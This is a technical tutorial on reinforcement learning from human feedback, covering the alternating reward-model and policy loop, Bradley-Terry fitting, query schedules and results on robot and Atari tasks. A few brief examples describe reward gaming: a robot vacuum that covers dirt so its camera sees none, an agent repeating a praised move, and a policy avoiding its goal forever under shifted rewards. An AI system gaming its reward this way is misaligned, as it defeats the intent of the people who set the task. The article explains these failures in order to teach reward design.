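# The RLHF loop: learning a reward model and a policy in alternation, with an actor-critic version

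## What problem does the loop solve, and what are its parts?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training an agent on a task for which it has no reward function. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies this function, which scores the agent's behaviour, and the agent learns by trial and error to maximise its total score. RLHF instead fits a model of the reward to a person's answers to questions about the agent's behaviour. The agent trains on that model for a while, then the person answers new questions and the process repeats. Researchers developed most of the technique on robots and video games, and AI companies later used it to train large language models.

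In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. Anyone can watch two short clips and pick the one that looks more like a backflip, but it is hard to define a backflip in terms of joint angles and velocities. So instead of writing a definition, the researchers compared 900 pairs of clips in less than an hour, and the robot learned to flip from those comparisons.

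The reward could be written by hand, though. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the same work, includes a reward function that the team wrote in two hours. It multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grows with height and two smaller terms. The robot trained with this function also flips, but the team found the result "a lot less elegant". This is their own impression of a single trick, so it is weak evidence about how well comparisons and hand-written rewards work in general.

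Hand-written rewards are generally worth avoiding because they can fail in several ways. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward when its camera sees no dirt, and may learn to cover the dirt up. Designers also add small rewards along the way to guide the agent, and these are hard to balance against the main goal. Some outcomes, such as a patient's death in a treatment-planning problem, seem to call for an infinite penalty, but standard algorithms can't handle infinite values, so the designer has to pick an arbitrary finite one. When several aims compete, the designer also has to set a trade-off between them, though nobody knows the right one.

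### States, returns and values

The standard model of the problem is the Markov decision process, which Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues write as a tuple $(S, A, P, R, d_0, \gamma)$ in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). A state $s \in S$ describes the agent's situation, which for Hopper means its joint angles and velocities. An action $a \in A$ is what the agent does, which for Hopper means applying torques to its joints. The environment then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$, which depends only on the current state and action. $R(s,a)$ is the reward for that step, and $d_0$ gives the probability of each starting state. "Transition" means both the move to a new state and the record of it, $(s, a, r, s')$, where $r$ is the reward.

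A trajectory is a whole run, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_H)$, and a segment is a short stretch cut from it. The return adds up the rewards along the way:

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h R(s_h, a_h)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives 100 steps from now adds about 0.37 to the return.

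The policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ gives the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. In deep reinforcement learning, it is a neural network with weights $\theta$. The goal of training is to find the $\theta$ with the highest expected return, $J(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]$, averaged over starting states and the randomness in the environment and the policy. Because actions affect which states come next, changing $\theta$ also changes the visitation distribution, which is how often the policy reaches each state and action. For example, a robot that has learned to jump spends time in mid-air states that a robot lying on its back never reaches.

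Two functions measure how good a situation is under a given policy:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\big[R(\tau) \mid s_0 = s\big]$$

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\big[R(\tau) \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\big]$$

$V$ is the return to expect from state $s$ if the agent follows $\pi$ throughout. $Q$ is the return to expect if it first takes action $a$, whatever the policy would have preferred, and follows $\pi$ afterwards. Averaging $Q$ over the policy's own choices gives $V$. In the other direction, $Q$ is one step of reward plus the discounted value of wherever that step leads:

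$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[Q_\pi(s,a)], \qquad Q_\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P}[V_\pi(s')]$$

The second equation is a form of the Bellman equation, and it lets an algorithm learn values from single transitions without waiting for a run to end. The advantage $A_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$ is how much better an action is than the policy's average. Suppose two actions have $Q$-values of 10 and 4, and the policy picks each with probability 1/2. Then $V$ is 7, the advantages are $+3$ and $-3$, and the policy should shift towards the first action.

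### Actor, critic and replay buffer

An actor-critic algorithm learns two functions together. The actor is the policy $\pi_\theta$. The critic, with parameters $\varphi$, predicts the future reward the policy will collect, usually by estimating $Q_\pi$. The algorithm makes the actor more likely to choose actions that the critic rates highly, and it keeps updating the critic as the actor changes. Without a critic, the algorithm would have to judge each action by the return that followed it, which also depends on luck and later actions.

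Algorithms of this kind differ in which data they train on. An on-policy algorithm such as PPO uses only transitions that the current policy has just produced. An off-policy algorithm such as SAC or TD3 also learns from transitions that earlier policies produced, which it stores in a replay buffer, $\mathcal{B}$. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, on-policy training is usually more stable, while off-policy training gets more out of each transition. In the ordinary setting, rewards in the buffer never go out of date because $R$ never changes.

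### An oracle in place of the reward

In RLHF, the agent has no access to $R$ but can ask an oracle, usually a human labeller, questions about behaviour. Each question is called a query. In the most common kind, the oracle sees two segments and picks the better one. The agent stores the answers in a preference dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and fits a reward model $R_\psi$ to them. This model is a function with parameters $\psi$ that replaces $R$ in all the formulas above. Most systems fit it using the Bradley-Terry model, which converts the difference between two segments' scores into the probability that one is preferred to the other.

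Wirth and colleagues formalize this setting as a Markov decision process with preferences. It keeps the usual states, actions, transition probabilities, starting states and discount, but replaces the reward with $\rho(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2)$, the probability that the oracle prefers the first trajectory to the second. Preferences are probabilistic because people make mistakes. The agent never observes $\rho$, only a sample of the oracle's answers.

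Most work goes further and assumes that a true reward, hidden from the agent, lies behind the answers. For Christiano and colleagues, a reward function $r$ generates a set of preferences if the oracle prefers segment $\sigma^1$ to $\sigma^2$ whenever the rewards in $\sigma^1$ add up to more:

$$\sum_t r(s^1_t, a^1_t) > \sum_t r(s^2_t, a^2_t)$$

This idealisation is useful in experiments. A researcher can replace the human with a synthetic oracle, a program that answers according to a game's real score, and then measure how much of that score the agent earns. Real people may have no such function, because their preferences may depend on the history of a run in ways that no function of the current state and action can express. Wirth and colleagues argue that the learned function need not match the person's own criterion, as long as the same policy is optimal under both.

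The person doesn't score every step, mostly because there are far too many. The backflip agent went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. Nine hundred comparisons between pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, cover between half an hour and an hour of footage, or roughly 1% of that experience. Watching all 70 hours at normal speed would take one person nearly two working weeks for a single trick, and Atari games can need thousands of hours of play.

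People also react slowly compared with a control loop. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) put the usual lag between an event and a person's reaction at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Their robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so it made about 6 to 24 more decisions before feedback on any one arrived.

Another problem with numerical scores is that people score the same step differently depending on how well the agent did before. MacGlashan and colleagues had online workers train a virtual dog to cross a grid, scoring each step on a slider from −50 to 50. For two rounds the dog was bad, alright or good at the task, depending on the group. In the third round every dog took the same safe but roundabout route, so the first step was identical for everyone. Its average score was +9.8 from people who had watched a bad dog, −18.3 after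 an alright one and −10.8 after a good one. Individual scores varied widely, and the last two groups did not differ reliably from each other. But the gap between the bad-dog group and the other two is clear, and it means that people were scoring improvement, so the same step gets a positive score early in training and a negative one later.

A comparison avoids some of this because the person judges both clips at the same time and by the same standard. Christiano and colleagues say they asked for comparisons mainly because people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

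Scoring every step can be feasible when training is short. In *GUIDE* (2024), trainers hover a mouse over a window while the agent acts, which gives a continuous rating at every time step. The system corrects for reaction time by assuming a constant delay. Hovering avoids the clumsiness of buttons, but someone still has to watch the whole time.

### Demonstrations and live rewards

Other ways of teaching an agent without a reward function start from demonstrations. Imitation learning copies what an expert does. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour, then trains the agent on it. Both need somebody who can perform the task, and no human can demonstrate a backflip in Hopper's body. An oracle only has to recognise good behaviour. Another problem with inverse reinforcement learning is that many reward functions fit the same demonstrations.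 A constant reward fits any behaviour, so the algorithm needs extra assumptions to rule it out. And since all the trajectories come from the expert, the agent gets no feedback on anything the expert never did, which makes it hard to do better than the expert.

The method closest to the RLHF loop is an agent that learns from a person who rewards it live. The simplest version treats each button press as the reward. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes a 2011 actor-critic system of this type, in which the reward is +0.5 for approval, −0.5 for disapproval and 0 for silence. The system learned useful policies when trainers were consistent and worse ones when they weren't. An agent that maximizes its total future praise may also repeat one praised move instead of finishing the task, because repeating the move earns more praise.

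*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a framework that avoids such loops by not summing feedback over time. The agent fits a model $\hat{H}(s,a)$ of the trainer's feedback and picks the action with the highest prediction, $\arg\max_a \hat{H}(s,a)$. Knox and Stone reason that an attentive trainer has already considered a move's long-term effects before praising it, so the feedback works as a direct label on the action. This makes learning fast. On Tetris, with nine human trainers, TAMER agents cleared about 66 lines a game by the third game, when most of the comparison programs had learned nothing yet. The best of those programs cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games.

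A TAMER agent inherits the trainer's foresight and limits. The RLHF loop instead learns a reward $R_\psi$ from people and trains the policy to maximise the sum of future rewards, so the policy can find routes to a good outcome that no labeller thought of. It can also train for hours without anyone watching.

### Where the loop came from

The loop was in use before it was called RLHF. In 2011 Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, described a cycle in which a robot demonstrates a policy, an expert ranks it against earlier ones, an algorithm fits an estimate of the return to the ranking, and the robot uses the estimate to find its next candidate. They were thinking of swarms of small robots, where the designer knows what the swarm should achieve but not how each robot should move, and they wanted the method to need only a few dozen to a couple of hundred rankings.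 Their 2012 paper, *APRIL*, added active learning, so that the algorithm chooses which behaviour to show the expert. In the same year Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, replaced whole runs with pairs of short snippets that start from the same state, although in their experiments a program with a known target policy gave the answers. A 2017 survey by Wirth and colleagues already contains a general loop in which the algorithm samples trajectories, queries the expert, fits a utility function and computes a new policy.

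Christiano and colleagues introduced deep networks that year, for both the policy and the reward model. Akrour and colleagues had worked on tasks with at most four degrees of freedom and a reward that was linear in hand-coded features. The new tasks included simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom, and Atari games with no hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues needed about a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier work but less than ten times the human time, because the clips were so short. They also stopped requiring the compared clips to start from the same state. This was risky because a clip may win only because it began in a better position, and Wirth and colleagues wrote that they knew of no algorithm that could handle such pairs, but the agents still learned. Kaufmann and colleagues later condensed the approach into one generic algorithm, in a survey that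 first appeared in 2023 and was published in a journal in 2025. Their algorithm maintains a policy $\theta$, a critic $\varphi$, a reward model $\psi$, a replay buffer $\mathcal{B}$ and a preference dataset $\mathcal{D}$. Each pass first updates the reward model and then trains the policy and critic on it.

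## What happens in one pass of the loop?

The algorithm that Kaufmann and colleagues give assumes an off-policy actor-critic agent. In pseudocode, it looks like this:

```
1  initialise θ (policy), φ (critic) and ψ (reward model)
2  fill B with trajectories from random behaviour; D ← ∅
3  for i = 1, ..., N:
       # reward learning
4      choose queries from B
5      put the queries to the oracle and add its answers to D
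6      update ψ on D
       # policy training
7      run π_θ and add the new trajectories to B
8      update θ using B and R_ψ
9      update φ using B and R_ψ
```

Lines 1 and 2 run once. The agent needs some behaviour to show the oracle before it has learned anything, so it starts by acting at random. Lines 4 to 9 make up one pass, and each of them changes at most one of the five quantities:

| Line | Reads | Changes |
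|---|---|---|
| 4. Choose queries | B | nothing |
| 5. Ask the oracle | the queries | D |
| 6. Fit the reward model | D | ψ |
| 7. Act | θ | B |
| 8. Update the actor | B, φ, ψ | θ |
| 9. Update the critic | B, θ, ψ | φ |

To choose queries, the agent cuts segments out of the trajectories in $\mathcal{B}$ and pairs them up. The simplest systems do this at random, and others also use the reward model to find pairs whose answer is hard to predict. Fitting the reward model usually means making the answers in $\mathcal{D}$ as likely as possible under the Bradley-Terry model.

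The pseudocode has the actor learn from $\mathcal{B}$ and $R_\psi$, but an actor-critic method also needs the critic for this step. In SAC, for example, the actor's update uses the critic's estimates rather than rewards. So an answer from the oracle takes a while to affect behaviour. It enters $\mathcal{D}$, then changes $\psi$, $\varphi$ and $\theta$ in turn before the agent acts differently. The new behaviour goes into $\mathcal{B}$, where the next queries come from.

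### Two separate stores

$\mathcal{B}$ and $\mathcal{D}$ are easy to confuse, partly because papers name them inconsistently. Kaufmann and colleagues use $\mathcal{D}$ for the preference dataset in their algorithm, but twice use it for the replay buffer in the surrounding text. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for this kind of learning, uses "annotation buffer" for the store of everything the agent has done, while *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) uses the same term for the store of the oracle's answers.

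The agent fills $\mathcal{B}$ with unjudged transitions by acting, which takes little effort, while $\mathcal{D}$ gains a labelled pair of segments only when the oracle answers. In the 50-million-step runs of Ibarz and colleagues, $\mathcal{B}$ held up to a million of the agent's transitions. $\mathcal{D}$ ended up with at most 6,800 labelled pairs, which covered less than 1% of the agent's steps.

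### An example with three states

A very small environment lets us follow every quantity. The agent starts in state S, where action $a$ leads to state L and action $b$ leads to state M. In both L and M, the only action is $c$, which ends the episode. The discount factor is 1, and the oracle prefers the route through M.

At the start, $R_\psi$ is 0 for all four state-action pairs, and the critic's estimates are also 0. The policy chooses $a$ and $b$ with probability 1/2 each. $\mathcal{B}$ contains some random runs through L and some through M, and $\mathcal{D}$ is empty.

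In the first pass, the agent takes one run of each type from $\mathcal{B}$ and asks the oracle which is better. The oracle picks the run through M, and the agent stores this answer as the first record in $\mathcal{D}$. The agent then updates $\psi$, so that the rewards along the M route now add up to more than those along the L route. The oracle judged the whole route, so its answer doesn't determine how to divide the credit between $b$ in S and $c$ in M.

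Next the agent acts. Since $\theta$ hasn't changed yet, about half of the new runs in $\mathcal{B}$ still go through L. The actor's update comes next, but it leaves $\theta$ unchanged because the critic still predicts 0 for both $a$ and $b$. Finally the critic learns from the new rewards, and $\varphi$ changes. If the reward model put all the credit on $c$ in M, the critic's first update raises only its estimate for $c$ in M. Its estimate for $b$ in S rises at the second update, because the critic values $b$ by $b$'s reward plus the estimated value of what follows.

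After this pass, four of the five quantities have changed, but the policy still chooses between its options with equal probability. It starts to favour $b$ once the critic's estimate for $b$ has gone up, and from then on a growing share of the data in $\mathcal{B}$ comes from the M route. The delay is this long only because the example makes one update per line. Real systems make thousands of small updates in each pass and alternate between critic and actor, so the policy begins to change within the same pass.

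If $\mathcal{B}$ stores a reward with each transition, the random runs from before the first pass still have a reward of 0 stored for $c$ in M, although $R_\psi$ now gives a different value.

### What the pseudocode leaves open

"Update $\psi$" could mean one gradient step or a hundred thousand, and the other lines are just as unspecific. Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on nine Atari games, give unusually complete settings. Their main loop has 500 passes. In each pass, the agent takes 100,000 steps while the reward model stays fixed, and it updates its value network every four steps, or about 25,000 times. The reward model then trains on 6,250 batches of 16 labelled pairs. That is 100,000 pairs per pass, drawn from a dataset of at most 6,800, so the model trains on the same pairs many times.

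Another example is PEBBLE, an off-policy algorithm built on SAC. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) tested it on simulated robots. On the walking and running tasks, it queries the oracle in sessions, one every 20,000 steps, or roughly every 20 episodes. For the two simpler robots, the researchers set total budgets of 1,400, 700 and 400 queries, with 140, 70 and 40 queries per session respectively. Each budget covered ten sessions, so a larger budget only increased the number of queries per session.

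The number of queries can also vary from pass to pass. PEBBLE keeps it constant, whereas Ibarz and colleagues start high and let it fall. By their formula, the full schedule has about 50 labels per pass early on and about 5 at the end, after an initial batch of 500. *B-Pref* compares constant, falling and rising schedules with the same total number of queries, using PEBBLE and a synthetic oracle that never makes mistakes. In most environments, neither a falling nor a rising schedule brought a large gain. This suggests the schedule matters less than one might expect, at least for this algorithm and with perfect answers.

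Asking many questions at once lets several people answer them in parallel, as Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) point out in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The drawback is that the reward model can't use the first answers in a batch to choose the later questions.

The pseudocode doesn't specify whether the reward model is retrained from scratch in each pass, either. PEBBLE initialises $\psi$ once, before the loop, and each session continues from the current weights. Ibarz and colleagues train their reward model on 50,000 batches before the main loop and then train it further in every pass. Refitting from random weights would take more compute, and the reward could jump between passes even where the answers hadn't changed.

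Implementations differ in which data they discard. Ibarz and colleagues keep every label but only the agent's latest million transitions, which is ten passes' worth. They also keep a set of human demonstrations in the buffer permanently. On Atari, Christiano and colleagues keep only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new ones still carry enough weight when the total becomes large.

The starting point also varies. *B-Pref* puts policy training before reward learning. Since the phases alternate, the order affects only the start of training, but that can matter. On Atari, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model for 200 epochs (full runs through the labels) before the policy started learning, because a policy that follows an untrained reward model might learn bad behaviour that later training never corrects. PEBBLE replaces the initial random behaviour with an exploration phase that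 rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states, and Ibarz and colleagues' agents first imitate human demonstrations. In both cases, the first questions put to the oracle cover more varied behaviour than random actions would produce.

### Versions for PPO and DQN

The reward-learning half works with any reinforcement learning algorithm. The second half has to change if the algorithm isn't an off-policy actor-critic method. For proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which is on-policy, the last three lines become:

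```
7      run π_θ for a fixed number of steps; score each step with R_ψ
8–9    update θ and φ on these steps only
```

After the update, these steps are no longer useful for training the policy, but they are still useful for queries, so the agent needs to keep some past trajectories. In the original algorithm, $\mathcal{B}$ supplies both training data and segments for the oracle. With PPO, it supplies only the segments. *B-Pref* includes a PPO version, called PrefPPO.

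A deep Q-network (DQN) has no separate actor. It learns $Q$ and acts by choosing the action with the highest estimate, apart from an occasional random action to keep exploring. This means that $\theta$ disappears, and one inner loop replaces the last three lines:

```
7–9    repeat:
           with probability ε take a random action,
               otherwise take the action with the highest Q_φ(s, a)
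           add the transition to B
           update φ on a random batch from B, with rewards from R_ψ
```

Ibarz and colleagues used this form. Their agents' share of random actions, $\varepsilon$, fell from 10% to 1% during the first 100,000 steps, and each update used a batch of 32 transitions. In the three-state example, a DQN agent would switch to $b$ as soon as its estimate for $b$ exceeded its estimate for $a$, whereas an actor-critic agent would shift its probabilities gradually.

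### Running the phases at the same time

As written, the algorithm is synchronous, so each step starts only after the previous one finishes. This causes no delay with a synthetic oracle, which answers instantly, but with a person the agent has to stop and wait. The contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds per query. At that speed, a session of 140 queries would hold up training for 7 to 12 minutes, or much longer if nobody is there to answer.

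Christiano and colleagues avoided this by running three processes at once, none of which waits for another to finish. One runs the policy and trains it on the current reward model (lines 7 to 9). Another picks pairs of segments from the resulting trajectories and sends them to a person to compare (lines 4 and 5). The third fits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far (line 6) and sends the latest parameters back to the first process.

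When the steps run asynchronously, the loop has no distinct passes. The reward can change between any two policy updates, and by the time a person answers a question, the policy may have changed since it produced the clips. But people can give feedback whenever they like. Kaufmann and colleagues consider asynchrony so important for practical use that they make it a criterion for inclusion in their survey, even though their own pseudocode runs the steps in order.

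Ibarz and colleagues used an intermediate arrangement when they had human labellers. Labels arrived about every six hours, or every 12 passes. In the meantime, the agent carried on and the reward model kept training on the existing labels.

Researchers who train language models use "asynchronous" for a different split. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proposes separating generating text from learning, so that a model can produce new samples while it trains on older ones. *LlamaRL* (2025) describes a large-scale system of this type. In the algorithm above, these systems separate acting (line 7) from updating the policy. They don't need a person to answer questions at the same time.

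### Christiano and colleagues' system and results

Christiano and colleagues trained the policy with on-policy methods, which they expected to cope better with a reward that keeps changing. On simulated robots they used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. On Atari they used advantage actor-critic (A2C), in which 16 copies of the agent play in parallel and each policy update uses 80 new transitions, five from each copy. A2C is the synchronous form of an older algorithm, A3C. "Synchronous" here means that the 16 copies update the policy together, and is unrelated to the oracle.

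The researchers also had to make sure that the answers were the agent's only information about the task. In the standard versions of some robot tasks, the episode ends when the robot falls over, so the agent can learn something about what to avoid from the ending alone. They replaced these endings with a penalty in the hidden reward, which the agent had to learn about through the oracle. In the Atari games, they blacked out the score.

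The rate of queries fell as training went on. On the robot tasks, a quarter of all comparisons came from a randomly initialised policy at the very start. After $T$ time steps, the rate of further labels was proportional to

$$\frac{2 \times 10^6}{T + 2 \times 10^6}$$

so it had halved after two million steps. On Atari there were 500 initial comparisons, and the constant was five million, which brings the rate down to a tenth after 45 million of the 50 million steps. The reward model needs to be decent from the start, which calls for many early labels, but it also needs some later ones as the agent reaches new situations. With real people the schedule was only approximate because contractors worked at uneven speeds.

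The main test used tasks with a known reward, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only for scoring. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 labels were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward, although results varied more between runs. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the agents did slightly better than with the true reward. The researchers guess that the learned reward gives credit to behaviour that usually leads to success, and so guides the agent earlier.

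Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. They did clearly better on one task, Ant, which uses a four-legged robot. The instructions for that task told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to help. These comparisons are rough because each human result comes from a single run, while the synthetic results average five, and because one author labelled two of the eight tasks.

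Atari was harder. Human labellers answered 5,500 queries per game on seven games, and the researchers also trained agents on synthetic labels:

- On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 synthetic labels were enough to match or come close to training on the true score.
- On Seaquest and Qbert, agents with synthetic labels got near that level but learned more slowly. With human labels, the Qbert agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of this game are confusing to judge.
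- On Breakout and SpaceInvaders, agents improved a lot but never caught up with training on the true score.
- On Enduro, a racing game, synthetic labels worked badly. A2C rarely overtakes another car by chance, so it seldom discovers what earns points. Human labellers rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent they trained beat the one trained on the true score.

On most of the games, human labels did about as well as synthetic ones or slightly worse. A set of human labels often worked about as well as a set of synthetic labels 40% smaller. The researchers suggest that mistakes, disagreements between contractors and the uneven pace of labelling may explain the gap. The procedure was cheap, though. They estimated that computing for an Atari run cost about $25 and that 5,000 labels cost about $36, assuming five hours of work at the US minimum wage.

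Some of the failures had more to do with the reinforcement learning algorithm than with the labels. Ibarz and colleagues later ran the loop on six of the same games with DQN and synthetic labels, and set their scores beside those of the earlier system, which they list under the name A3C:

| Game | DQN, 6,800 labels | A3C, 5,500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 100 | 20 |
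| Enduro | 1,600 | 0 |
| Pong | 19 | 20 |
| Qbert | 5,800 | 13,000 |
| Seaquest | 1,000 | 1,200 |

DQN did far better than A3C on Enduro and Breakout and far worse on BeamRider and Qbert. The algorithm may not explain every gap, because the systems also differ in other ways, such as the number of labels and the earlier system's use of several reward models. But it very likely explains the gap on Enduro, because A3C does poorly on that game even when it trains on the true score.

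## How do the oracle's answers become a reward function?

The oracle only says which of two segments is better, but the policy is trained on a numerical reward for every step. Converting the oracle's answers into rewards requires an assumption about how the oracle chooses.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Write $R_\psi(\sigma) = \sum_t R_\psi(s_t, a_t)$ for the summed reward of a segment. Suppose the oracle perceives each sum with a random error $\varepsilon$ and picks whichever segment looks better. It then prefers $\sigma^1$ when

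$$R_\psi(\sigma^1) + \varepsilon_1 > R_\psi(\sigma^2) + \varepsilon_2$$

How often this happens depends on the distribution of the errors. Kaufmann and colleagues note that one choice, the standard Gumbel distribution, gives a simple formula. The difference between two independent Gumbel errors follows a logistic distribution, so with $\Delta = R_\psi(\sigma^1) - R_\psi(\sigma^2)$,

$$P_\psi(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}} = \frac{\exp R_\psi(\sigma^1)}{\exp R_\psi(\sigma^1) + \exp R_\psi(\sigma^2)}$$

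This is the Bradley-Terry model. Equal sums give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often the stronger one wins. The sum has no discount factor, so under this model the timing of an event within a segment doesn't affect the oracle's preference.

Let $y$ be 1 if the oracle preferred the first segment, 0 if it preferred the second and 0.5 for a tie. (If a labeller can't compare two clips at all, Christiano and colleagues drop the pair.) Making the answers as likely as possible is the same as minimising the cross-entropy loss:

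$$L(\psi) = -\sum_{(\sigma^1, \sigma^2, y) \in \mathcal{D}} \Big[ y \log P_\psi(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + (1-y) \log P_\psi(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1) \Big]$$

For a single answer, the derivative of the loss with respect to $\Delta$ is $P_\psi - y$. A gradient step of size $\eta$ therefore changes the parameters by

$$\eta\,(y - P_\psi)\big(\nabla_\psi R_\psi(\sigma^1) - \nabla_\psi R_\psi(\sigma^2)\big)$$

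The step raises the rewards in the preferred segment and lowers those in the other, by an amount that depends on how far the prediction was from the answer. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) still describes this way of fitting rewards as the standard framework.

### One answer, worked through

In the three-state example, suppose the reward model is a table of four numbers, all initially 0. The oracle prefers the route through M ($b$, then $c$) to the one through L ($a$, then $c$), so $y = 1$, while the model predicts 0.5. A step of size 1 adds 0.5 to $(S,b)$ and $(M,c)$ and subtracts 0.5 from $(S,a)$ and $(L,c)$. The rewards now sum to $+1$ on the route through M and $-1$ on the route through L, so the predicted probability that the oracle prefers M rises to $1/(1+e^{-2}) \approx 0.88$.

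Further steps on the same answer have less and less effect:

| Gradient steps | $(S,b)$ and $(M,c)$, each | $(S,a)$ and $(L,c)$, each | $\Delta$ | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 2.0 | 0.881 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.62 | 2.5 | 0.922 |
| 10 | 0.95 | −0.95 | 3.8 | 0.978 |
| 100 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 6.0 | 0.998 |

If a reward function already ranks every pair in $\mathcal{D}$ as the oracle did, doubling it brings every prediction closer to certainty and lowers the loss. So with a perfectly consistent oracle, the rewards never settle, because no finite rewards maximize the likelihood. An oracle that sometimes contradicts itself doesn't cause this problem. If it picked the M route 9 times out of 10, the best fit would predict that choice with probability 0.9, which means $\Delta = \ln 9 \approx 2.2$.

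This is one reason for regularisation, which penalises extreme solutions. In the example, adding 0.1 times the sum of the squared rewards to the loss makes the four numbers settle at about $\pm 0.53$. Ibarz and colleagues use a similar penalty on the predicted rewards and another on the network's weights. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues bound the output with a tanh function, which keeps each step's reward between −1 and 1.

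Regularisation also limits overfitting, since a network with many weights can memorise a few thousand answers. Christiano and colleagues hold out $1/e$ of the answers, about 37%, and adjust the weight penalty to keep the loss on the held-out answers between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

### What the answers leave open

Even unlimited answers may not determine the reward function. If both segments have $k$ steps, adding a constant $c$ to every reward adds $kc$ to both sums, so $\Delta$ stays the same. *B-Pref* compares only segments of equal length, as most of these systems do, so its answers contain no information about the constant.

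The constant is harmless when every episode has the same length, because it adds the same amount to every policy's return, but it matters when the agent can influence an episode's length. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of a grid world with a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every reward makes each step worth +1, and the best policy is then to avoid the goal forever. They found that the standard fit performed catastrophically in such tasks unless they added a workaround. Christiano and colleagues had removed early endings for another reason, and this also made the constant harmless.

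A subtler problem is that error-free answers about outcomes rank them but don't show how much better one is than another, so a reward function can agree with every answer and still produce the wrong policy. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that wins a prize or loses 10 with equal probability. An oracle that never errs prefers winning to safety and safety to losing, whatever the prize is. But the gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 and not if it is 9.

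The oracle's errors help because the model assumes they are rarer when the difference in reward is larger, so their frequency measures that difference. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that noisy comparisons are strictly more informative than noiseless ones. With unlimited noisy comparisons between segments of any length, the data determine the reward of every transition that can occur. The proof needs the errors to follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and the oracle to answer each query many times.

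Real datasets fall far short of this. In the gamble, a Bradley-Terry oracle would wrongly choose safety over the prize about once in 60,000 answers if the prize is 11, and once in 8,100 if it is 9. No one will collect enough answers to detect that difference. If all the rewards were a tenth as large, the error rates would be 25% and 29%, and a few thousand answers to this one query would distinguish them.

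Noise in the oracle's answers fixes the scale of the rewards only relative to the oracle's reliability. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a version of the model in which a rationality coefficient $\beta$ multiplies the reward difference $\Delta$. A high $\beta$ means the oracle is reliable, and $\beta = 0$ means its answers are random. Doubling $\beta$ has the same effect on the answers as doubling every reward, so we can't distinguish the two from the data. Most systems set $\beta$ to 1.

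Ibarz and colleagues had trouble learning reward sizes on Atari with a synthetic oracle that made no errors. A comparison between rewards of 10 and 11 produces the same label as one between 10 and 100, so the model can learn the difference only if it happens to see other pairs that link the two. In Seaquest, their reward model didn't learn how much larger the game's reward is for bringing divers to the surface than for shooting enemies.

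### Normalisation and ensembles

The answers don't determine the constant, and the fitted scale depends on the oracle's noise and the regularisation, so the designer has to choose both. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best, but it affects training by scaling the critic's targets and the policy's updates. Many algorithms also give the policy a small bonus for keeping its actions random. If the rewards shrink while the bonus stays fixed, the policy becomes more random.

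Ibarz and colleagues normalise the reward model's output every 100,000 steps to mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05 over the labelled segments. They found this standard deviation by experiment and report that it matters for stable training. Christiano and colleagues also use 0.05 on Atari but 1 on the robot tasks. In the three-state example, normalising to 0.05 gives rewards of $\pm 0.05$ after one gradient step or a hundred, so the growth in the table above doesn't affect the policy. Normalisation can't correct the ratios between rewards. The zero mean also matters if episodes can end early, because it makes some rewards positive, which can make prolonging the episode worthwhile.

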